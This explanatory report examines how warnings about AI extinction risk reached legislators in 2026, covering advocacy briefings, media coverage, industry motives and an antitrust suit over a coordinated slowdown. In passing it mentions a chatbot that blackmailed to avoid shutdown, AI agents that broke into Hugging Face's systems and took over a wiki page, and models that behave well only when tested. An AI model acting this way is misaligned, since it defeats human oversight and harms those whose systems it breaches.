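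### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Its staff write to legislators without an introduction, ask for a meeting, explain why superintelligence could kill everyone and then ask for their public support. It began in Britain in late 2024 by writing to every member of both houses of Parliament. ControlAI (2026) reports that, with fewer than 15 staff, it had briefed 279 legislators in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States by March 2026. About 30,000 people also used its online tools to send 160,000 messages to their representatives.

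The Canadian programme consisted of one man, a former safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group who posts as Ishual. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports briefing more than 135 legislators in 16 months, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026), who devised the plan that ControlAI follows, gave figures for Britain in February.

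| Country | Briefed | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | more than 150 legislators by February 2026 | 112 |
| Canada | more than 135 legislators by November 2026 | more than 40 |
| United States | more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 | no figure given |

All these counts come from ControlAI's own people. The American count, from ControlAI's page about its US work, combines members with staff, so a meeting with a junior aide counts as much as one with a senator. The group also says that about half of the British legislators it briefs go on to support the campaign, which fits Alfour's numbers only if many signed without a briefing. Politicians who agree to meet a stranger about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

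*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment, counted 125 supporters in Britain after sixteen months. It compared the campaign with eight others, including ones by Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, and judged further funding among the best uses of money for anyone who takes extinction risk seriously. That total is impressive for so small a group, but it is less than a tenth of the members of the two houses, and a politician gives up little by signing a statement. By the spring of 2026, the campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment described superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight".

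### Paid videos and unlikely allies

For most of the decade donors paid to reach experts and officials, but from 2025 some campaigners also paid to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute started an accelerator for such work in 2025, planned to spend $100,000 a month on it and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship trained about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of what they made in that time to deal with AI's effects on society.

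Many of these videos never mentioned extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly covers AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70 per cent women. Green took ControlAI's money for his science channel but said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI. The videos may have familiarised people with the subject, but they don't seem to have made it a priority.

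The Future of Life Institute also looked for political allies by gathering signatures for a declaration of AI policy priorities, including "Keeping Humans In Charge" and accountability for AI companies. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed. The institute's head of communications boasted that no other issue had Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck "fighting for the same thing". The broad wording lets people sign for different reasons, and some of the allies worry about jobs or children and do not expect AI to kill anyone.

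Humans First tried something similar from the right, presenting AI regulation to President Trump's supporters as a way to protect families. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First to a project of the Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and reports that an attempt to campaign jointly with the left failed.

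Sanders and Bannon both took part in a Washington summit on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Axios had reported the day before that Coxon would join them. An event with a senator and a former White House adviser on the programme usually takes longer than six days to arrange, so Coxon was probably joining one that others had already planned. This is some of the better evidence for the persuasion view, and Leike had no similar event to join in 2024.

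### Respectable language or plain warnings

Campaigners disagree about whether officials had rejected the argument or had never heard it. Alfour writes that most policy groups assumed officials needed persuading, so they worried about looking respectable and staying inside the Overton window. Some warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and advised it to talk about current issues. Alfour thinks most legislators had not been told the argument, and that the remedy was to get their attention and explain it.

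A good deal of evidence suggests that officials knew little. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, few members of Congress had heard of deepfakes, or convincing AI forgeries, before thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls playing a fake recording of President Biden's voice in January 2024. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written in the summer of 2026 by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that senior policymakers typically start a meeting unaware that serious people see a large problem. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber" and one mentioned "takeover".

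Other officials had heard the argument and set it aside, as the White House did in 2016. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI in 2023, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In the plan they published in May 2024, he and three colleagues asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and left regulation to the committees. The CeSIA essay counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed superhuman AI or loss of control by mid-2026, but only about three who would push for safety even if it hurt their own interests. Alfour's diagnosis does not explain why the other 37 or so, who were informed, had done so little.

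The same essay gives examples of self-censorship. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then refused to sign. It had once taken the page about risks off its own website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets. Soares and Yudkowsky also oppose this tactic. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people sound insincere when they hide their main worry behind jobs or water use, and that listeners notice.

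Coxon's resignation partly supports the case for blunt warnings. He wrote that AI "could kill us all", and dozens of legislators responded within three days. But he had just left one of the companies concerned, and people may accept a warning from an insider that they would dismiss from a campaigner. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also told Solender that visitors with extreme predictions usually lost credibility.

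A different criticism is that the movement has few ordinary supporters. Transformer reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. John Sherman, a former television producer who took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, wants campaigners to seek out people who are worried about their children or about data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks a few unaccountable investors and executives are the root of both the risk of extinction and job losses. He doubts that experts alone can ever match the industry's money.

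Anton Leicht, a prominent commentator on AI policy, opposes building such a movement. He expects popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, to displace measures against extinction risk in whatever law eventually passes. In his view, the campaigners' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and they could lose both if a popular movement were badly run. ControlAI agrees with him about data centres and refuses to support a moratorium on them because it would not prevent superintelligence.

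Angry language also carries a risk. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement, but parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written online about extinction risk, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Transformer counters that decades of dire climate warnings led to little violence against oil executives, perhaps because the climate movement gave angry people something else to do.

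### Money and repetition

David Sacks, until recently President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Open Philanthropy of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI. As evidence, he notes that 83 per cent of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States (Fortune, 2025). Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 lists the same figures, along with 40 per cent for Canada and 36 per cent for the Netherlands. American donors had campaigned far less in those two countries, so money is a poor explanation for the gap between the United States and China.

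Critics also quote spending totals that cover more than AI. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers close to effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, but such grantmakers also pay for malaria nets and animal welfare. A more serious objection is that some donors have had a financial stake in the outcome. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's largest funders, were early investors in Anthropic, which could gain from rules that burden its rivals. Crozier (2026) made this charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, nine days after Coxon resigned.

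The usual reply is that industry spends more and has better access. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Meta and Google lobby about much besides AI, but company briefings also fill the gap in expertise that the fellowships were meant to fill. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in the spring of 2026 to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Some of the aides' employers were drafting the federal AI bill. In Brussels, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These figures show that campaigners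 were not the only ones seeking influence, but not that anyone's influence was proper.

From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* makes a different accusation, that legislators heard a one-sided story from groups with the same donor while mainstream researchers were busy with their work. Campaigners openly defend repetition. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, so one half-hour meeting with a minister's aide is unlikely to achieve much. The essay urges funders to stop treating repeated messages as a waste of money.

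Critics can answer that repetition also makes false claims convincing. The essay recommends that officials hear the warning from several independent people, but groups that share donors and friends are only partly independent.

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, gave fellow creators an example of how much presentation matters. His video on an Anthropic experiment, in which one of the company's chatbots resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, did badly at first. He found another detail in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video got 10 million views. The research was the same under both titles, but it was real, and so were the July break-ins, which no campaigner arranged.

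### Who reacted first and what was ready

Several of the politicians who spoke up early in September had already heard the argument. Sanders had the closest ties to campaigners. Ted Lieu had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and Josh Hawley had heard Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testify that July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) names Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, first among those who reacted. He had posted in March 2023 that something was coming and "We aren't ready". Ted Cruz also had early contact with the subject, but it did not make him an ally. He chaired a Senate hearing on AI in November 2016, with one of OpenAI's founders among the witnesses, and nine years later he tried to stop states from regulating AI.

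Outsiders cannot tell whether the office of Anna Paulina Luna, one of the first to respond, was on ControlAI's list, because ControlAI does not name the American offices on it.

Even a long list of earlier contacts would prove little, because campaigners briefed more than 90 offices, about one in six of all those in Congress. If the briefings had no effect, about one in six of the members who reacted would still have been briefed. A much higher share would suggest that the briefings mattered, though members who were already worried may also have been more willing to meet campaigners.

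The record on proposals is clearer. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described the bill by Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as already being prepared 33 hours after Coxon's first post. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, drew on the same report but wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill, which is hard to reconcile with that timing. LaCasse also connected legislators' fear of losing control of AI to the summer's cyber incidents, which campaigners had not caused.

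Most of the proposals were not the campaigners' first choices. By November the Center for AI Policy's model bill, a draft by ControlAI and a treaty by MIRI were all available. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) names all three, but none is among the seven federal bills and drafts it lists. Only the Sanders–Casar ban comes close to what ControlAI and MIRI had asked for. Its sponsor had also met MIRI's leaders, so of the proposals before Congress, this is the one that organised persuasion most plausibly shaped.

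Persuasion explains the timing less well. ControlAI had briefed its 90 congressional offices by March, but dozens of members spoke up only after Coxon resigned in September. ControlAI could test whether its briefings contributed by comparing the offices it had briefed with the members who spoke up that week.

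## The view that the industry promoted the alarm

Campaigners did much to prepare Congress for the warning, but some of the people who repeated it in September 2026 ran the companies that build the technology. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames those companies for the whole story. He thinks the industry set the terms of the debate by drawing on old tales about intelligent machines and by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand. Politicians and journalists have little practice in questioning such people. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied "Wow. Oh my god" on 9 September when Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable".

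A warning of extinction also advertises the product, since people would fear a takeover only from an extraordinarily capable one. Investors who believe the warning may pay more for a share of the company. If governments respond with licences and compulsory tests, large companies can afford the lawyers but small ones may not. The public may also prefer a company that talks about the danger if somebody is bound to build the technology anyway. Anthropic has explained its own existence in roughly this way. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, adds that talk of runaway machines partly distances executives from their own bad choices.

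Critics who study the ethics of AI made similar points years earlier. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to the 2023 pause letter partly because it treated AI as a powerful mind. In their view, the harm came from companies and the systems they chose to sell. Ball quotes Bender's more recent complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

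These critics often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. Companies may have spread the fear deliberately, as marketing. Their leaders and staff may sincerely believe the warning and happen to profit from it. Or journalists may repeat what people in the industry tell them, whatever the motive. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks whether the talk is hype to attract investment, but sets the question aside because she thinks the talk is convenient for the executives either way. That convenience is enough for her argument about present harms, but it does not explain why the alarm spread when it did, because the talk was just as convenient in 2024.

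### Deliberate marketing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have made similar accusations about later models that companies called too dangerous for general release. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is withholding a model as a precaution or for publicity, and the decision attracts press coverage in either case.

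Critics also point to timing. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4 and two days before OpenAI launched a ChatGPT app for the iPhone. Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution" within days of the first release of GPT-6 Astra. But AI companies launch products so often that many warnings would fall near a launch by chance. If a company has a notable launch every 60 days, and a critic counts any warning within two weeks before or after one, about 28 of every 60 days qualify. Nearly half of all warnings would then look timed even if the company chose their dates at random. To show deliberate timing, a critic would have to list every warning and launch and find a much higher share than that.

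Share offerings are rarer, so a warning that coincided with one would be harder to attribute to chance. Its wording would still matter, because securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to list its risks, and cautious lawyers may have written a warning that appears in a prospectus.

Lennard finds the September timing suspicious for a different reason: opposition to data centres was growing and New York was banning AI from classrooms. But most Americans had turned against data centres by March, and employees had been issuing warnings since well before then. She acknowledges that AI shares fell during the week of alarm. Share prices move for many reasons, but a campaign to raise valuations should push them up, at least in the short run.

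Jacob Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote in his posts, "This is not a marketing stunt." Anthropic employees who leave within their first six months keep none of their shares, and Coxon left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he would profit if fear raised the value of the whole industry. But he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which were unlikely to raise its share price. Bode objects that Coxon had already made a small fortune, which makes his sacrifice smaller but gives him no reason to exaggerate.

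One employee's finances are weak evidence about his employers' motives, and the companies' own conduct is better evidence. In July, Hugging Face announced the attack on its computers before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI had also failed to disclose that its agents took over a German wiki page. A company that wanted people to fear its models could have publicised both incidents immediately. Defenders of the marketing explanation can reply that companies advertise only the dangers that make them look brilliant, such as a forecast of superintelligence, and not those that make them look careless, such as a break-in that they did not notice for days. This reply fits OpenAI's behaviour rather well, since it published detailed figures on its progress towards automated research. But it also makes the explanation harder to test, because both talking about danger and keeping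 quiet now count as evidence for it.

### Rules that favour large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. It does so through compliance costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. If every AI developer had to pay $10 million for safety tests, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of that revenue, while a start-up with $10 million would have nothing left.

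Whether a rule has this effect depends on whom it covers. California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, covered only the most expensive models, so it would have burdened the leading companies and spared most of their smaller competitors. When Altman proposed licences in 2023, he also told senators that new laws should not hold back small companies and open-source developers. A month later *TIME* reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, partly by arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

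OpenAI's record therefore fits a marketing motive better than an attempt at regulatory capture. A company can look powerful and responsible just by talking about the risks, but it needs rules to pass if it wants them to keep out competitors. Critics often accuse the industry of both motives, and some companies may have both, but evidence that a company fought a rule counts against the claim that it raised the alarm to get that rule.

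Industry money has mostly gone to stopping regulation. In August 2025 executives and investors put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among the main backers. The backers copied Fairshake, a fund that had spent heavily to defeat politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency, and hired two of its senior people. Meta started a separate fund with tens of millions of dollars to support Californian candidates of either party who opposed AI regulation, and soon afterwards started another for the rest of the country. In November, Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored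 a bill on the safety of frontier models.

The capture argument would predict opposition from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many start-ups. It would not predict opposition from Brockman or Meta, since both stood to gain from rules that kept small competitors out. Anthropic fits the argument better. It warns about extinction, asks governments to put outside evaluators in every frontier company, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But the evaluators would be placed in Anthropic and its largest competitors, not in companies too small to count as frontier developers.

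### The request for an antitrust waiver

Officials became more suspicious when the companies asked for help in slowing down together. Dario Amodei wrote in an essay of 12 September that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption, which would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat" is business slang for protection from competition. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

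The suspicion crosses party lines. Senator Josh Hawley, who was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, called the request a ruse but also proposed a way to hold safety talks without an exemption. The companies may not need one. One position that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors was that existing antitrust law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation.

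President Trump was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason. The capture argument depends on rules that would protect the large companies, but he asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is compatible with his administration's complaint about moats, which was about the exemption, not regulation.

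### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs want triple damages for themselves and other subscribers, and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

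The plaintiffs say the companies made this agreement in public. According to Levine's summary of their account in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's essay was the offer. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July. They argue that subscribers pay for steady improvements as well as for today's model, so slower improvement at the same price is a hidden price rise. They concede that no such effect has yet appeared in any product.

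These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due in mid-October. The court had not certified a class, which would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers. The first case conference is due on 23 December.

A victory for the plaintiffs would not show that the alarm was invented. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) points out that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, have no internal documents and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not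 object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules.

The complaint contains one piece of evidence about motive, Amodei's remark that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel would want that, since its members could spend less on competing while charging the same prices. But a company that truly feared its own technology would want it too, because slowing down alone would let a competitor take the lead.

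### Sincere belief that happens to pay

Ball does not think the executives are lying. He writes that they have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Selection is a simpler explanation for how a whole industry could come to hold such beliefs. People who expect AI to be moderately useful have little reason to found a company devoted to superintelligence, and investors seeking enormous returns have little reason to fund them. Those who do found such companies tend to believe AI is immensely powerful, and many will conclude that it is also dangerous.

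The record supports this explanation better than deliberate deceit. Altman's warning about superhuman AI, which a senator read back to him in 2023, dates from early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI. That May he told Musk in a private email, which later came out in their legal dispute, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. The email shows how easily fear of AI became a reason to start a company. It also suggests that the fear was real, though Altman was writing to a rich man who was already afraid of AI and whose support he wanted.

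Sincere people can still be biased, but here the bias could run in either direction. Someone who works at a frontier lab has a reason to think AI is powerful, because that makes the work important, and a reason to think it is fairly safe, because otherwise they should perhaps resign. The most comfortable belief is that AI is very dangerous but less so if one's own company builds it. Coxon attributed a similar belief to his former colleagues, saying they kept racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Outsiders should be especially wary of the claim that one's own company would be safer, because it turns a warning about the technology into a reason to keep developing it.

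The warnings also began decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which counts against the claim that the industry created the story. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was promoting an AI product. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have done most to spread the warning, want to shut down the frontier labs' main business. Wealthy technology investors did pay for some of the early work, and the labs later hired many people who had read it. The companies took up an existing warning and gave it a much larger audience.

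### A press that repeats what the industry says

The best-known study of who appears in AI news is *An Industry-Led Debate*, which J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen published in 2018 at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. They examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

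These figures support the complaint that technology companies largely decide what counts as AI news. They are much weaker evidence that companies used the press to spread fear, because most of the stories were about new products and often presented AI as the solution to some problem. The study also covers only one country, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. A similar count for September 2026 would need to separate company spokespeople from employees who contradicted them.

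The first reports mainly repeated statements by Coxon and Evan Hubinger, neither of whom was speaking for Anthropic, and did not follow the companies' official line. Executives became central to the story only after Amodei's essay appeared four days later.

Bode accuses the press of telling people that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone, and he mocks *The New York Times* for presenting Coxon as a brave rebel. He is right that Coxon offered no new evidence of danger. But Coxon's claim was about what AI developers believe. Several colleagues had confirmed it, and it did not depend on whether machines are conscious.

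Ball's complaint is more persuasive. He was dismayed by how rarely journalists asked why Coxon and Hubinger should know, and thinks most assumed that the people who make a technology understand it best. Someone who trains language models may know a lot about how they behave in tests, but that does not make them an expert on whether governments will react in time or how a conflict between people and machines would end. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts on such questions. Reporters could have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10 per cent, and readers would have learned more from his answer than from the number.

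Reporters' habit of deferring to insiders probably helped the warning spread after Coxon posted it. But it cannot explain why his resignation got so much more attention than Jan Leike's, since reporters had the same habit in 2024 and Leike was the more senior insider.

### What a motive can show

If a company profits from a warning, that is a reason to give the warning less weight, but not evidence that it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. If an honest expert is three times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real as when it is not, the expert's warning should move those odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A warning from a salesman who would raise the alarm in either case gives the listener no reason to raise or lower the 10 per cent estimate.

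Self-interest is also a reason to discount reassurances about AI. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta have money at stake when they oppose AI rules, as does Nvidia when it promotes freely available models. Evidence that does not rest on anyone's word is more useful to a sceptical reader. For example, the July attack breached Hugging Face's computers, regardless of what OpenAI's executives stood to gain from talking about danger.

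Lawsuits and leaks exposed tobacco companies' internal papers, so historians can say with confidence that the companies deceived the public. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", while the industry was publicly disputing evidence that smoking causes cancer. Comparable evidence about AI would be messages from executives privately calling the risk of extinction negligible while planning to warn about it, or records of a company testing which warnings most impressed investors. Instructions to employees to give reporters risk estimates higher than their own would also count.

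The little testimony available is evidence against this view. Coxon said that executives played down their fears to the press, and his colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. But Coxon named no executives, and both men were describing colleagues who share their general outlook. *Buist v. Anthropic* could produce better evidence. If the court does not dismiss the case, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages about the slowdown, including those executives exchanged before Amodei published his essay.

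## Which questions reach officials

Alignment researchers have raised dozens of questions since 2000, and by the end of September 2026 members of Congress had written bills on two of them. One bill addresses the difficulty of building a machine that lets people switch it off, and would require a "kill switch". The other would ban superintelligence, which no one has a method for controlling. Neither bill deals with how to tell whether a model behaves well only during testing, a problem safety researchers have written about for years.

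News coverage could determine which questions reach officials, since McCombs and Shaw found that the issues in the news closely matched the issues voters named. But the main studies of AI measure either what appears in the news or how legislators respond to a message, not the link between news coverage and legislators' responses.

### AI's dangers in the news

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI that outlets in six countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify the harms each article reported and sort them into seven categories. They also classified 300 of the harms by hand, and the model scored 0.90 out of 1 against their answers on a standard measure of accuracy. The final sample contained almost 37,000 harms from 12,385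 articles.

Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 37 per cent of the American articles, 45 per cent of the South African ones and 25 per cent of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, was about as common. Alignment falls under the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles. That figure overstates the attention to alignment, because the category also covers chatbots that make mistakes or have weak safeguards.

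American outlets differed by political leaning. These are the shares of articles that mentioned each kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often used the same label for different complaints. Under the label of discrimination, left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and right-leaning ones on a Google model that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Under safety, Allaham and colleagues found left-leaning outlets writing about chatbots with crude safeguards and right-leaning ones about machines that might wipe out humanity. Yet YouGov found that liberals became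 more afraid of extinction than conservatives between 2023 and 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if readers simply absorbed this coverage. The contrast is only suggestive, because Allaham and colleagues gave examples of extinction stories but did not count them, and their sample ends almost two years before the second YouGov poll.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) extended the same researchers' earlier work to 16,312 articles across 27 countries, with six categories of risk. Existential risk ranked fifth in coverage, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. Most reporting on AI's dangers concerned other risks even though the period included the pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit.

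Both studies describe coverage but cannot show its effects. Neither measured what readers or officials thought, and editors may have been following politicians rather than leading them. The researchers in the six-country study could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, largely because the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Many officials presumably read paywalled newspapers, which the sample may underrepresent.

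Congress doesn't seem to have copied the order of topics in the news. Heonuk Ha found that AI bills in Congress clustered around themes such as innovation, security, data governance and healthcare, according to Grossmann's introduction of the work in *Making AI policy*, a Niskanen Center podcast. Security overlaps with the stories about misuse, but innovation is a promise of AI rather than a danger.

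### Who writes about long-term danger in Sweden

Newspapers also print arguments by outsiders, and these could bring a technical question to officials more directly than news reports do. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched an archive of Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics divided up the pieces and judged whether each one's main argument was about a concrete short-term risk, a hypothetical or existential long-term risk, or no risk at all.

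The study classified 31 pieces as being about short-term risk, 11 as being about long-term risk and 32 as neither. The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and short-term risks accounted for more of the increase than long-term ones. Politicians wrote none of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. The study's figures for politicians are slightly inconsistent. It credits them with 14 pieces but classifies only 12, nine of which were not about risk. Computer scientists wrote more pieces than academics from any other discipline, but none on long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces.

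Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, are leading the Swedish debate. They base this on who writes opinion pieces, but a minister can propose a new AI policy without writing for a newspaper. They did not measure public opinion or the work of parliament, so they cannot say whether the academics influenced either.

Questions about AI alignment may not have reached officials. AlphaGalileo's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence* describes a review of Swedish parliamentary debates from 2016 to 2022. Malmborg, the researcher who did the review, found few traces of disagreement between the parties and thinks the Nordic countries copy most of their AI policy from the European Union. If so, a professor who wants to change Swedish policy might have more influence by writing to EU officials.

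### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

An experiment on officials provides stronger evidence about cause. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and the rest received only background on the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, and another was about competition with China. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the material, signed up for a webinar or attended one, according to a summary on The Living Library.

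Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the plain email. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Legislators were as interested in the ethics of AI as in its economic value. This was true of both parties, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a summary by the researchers.

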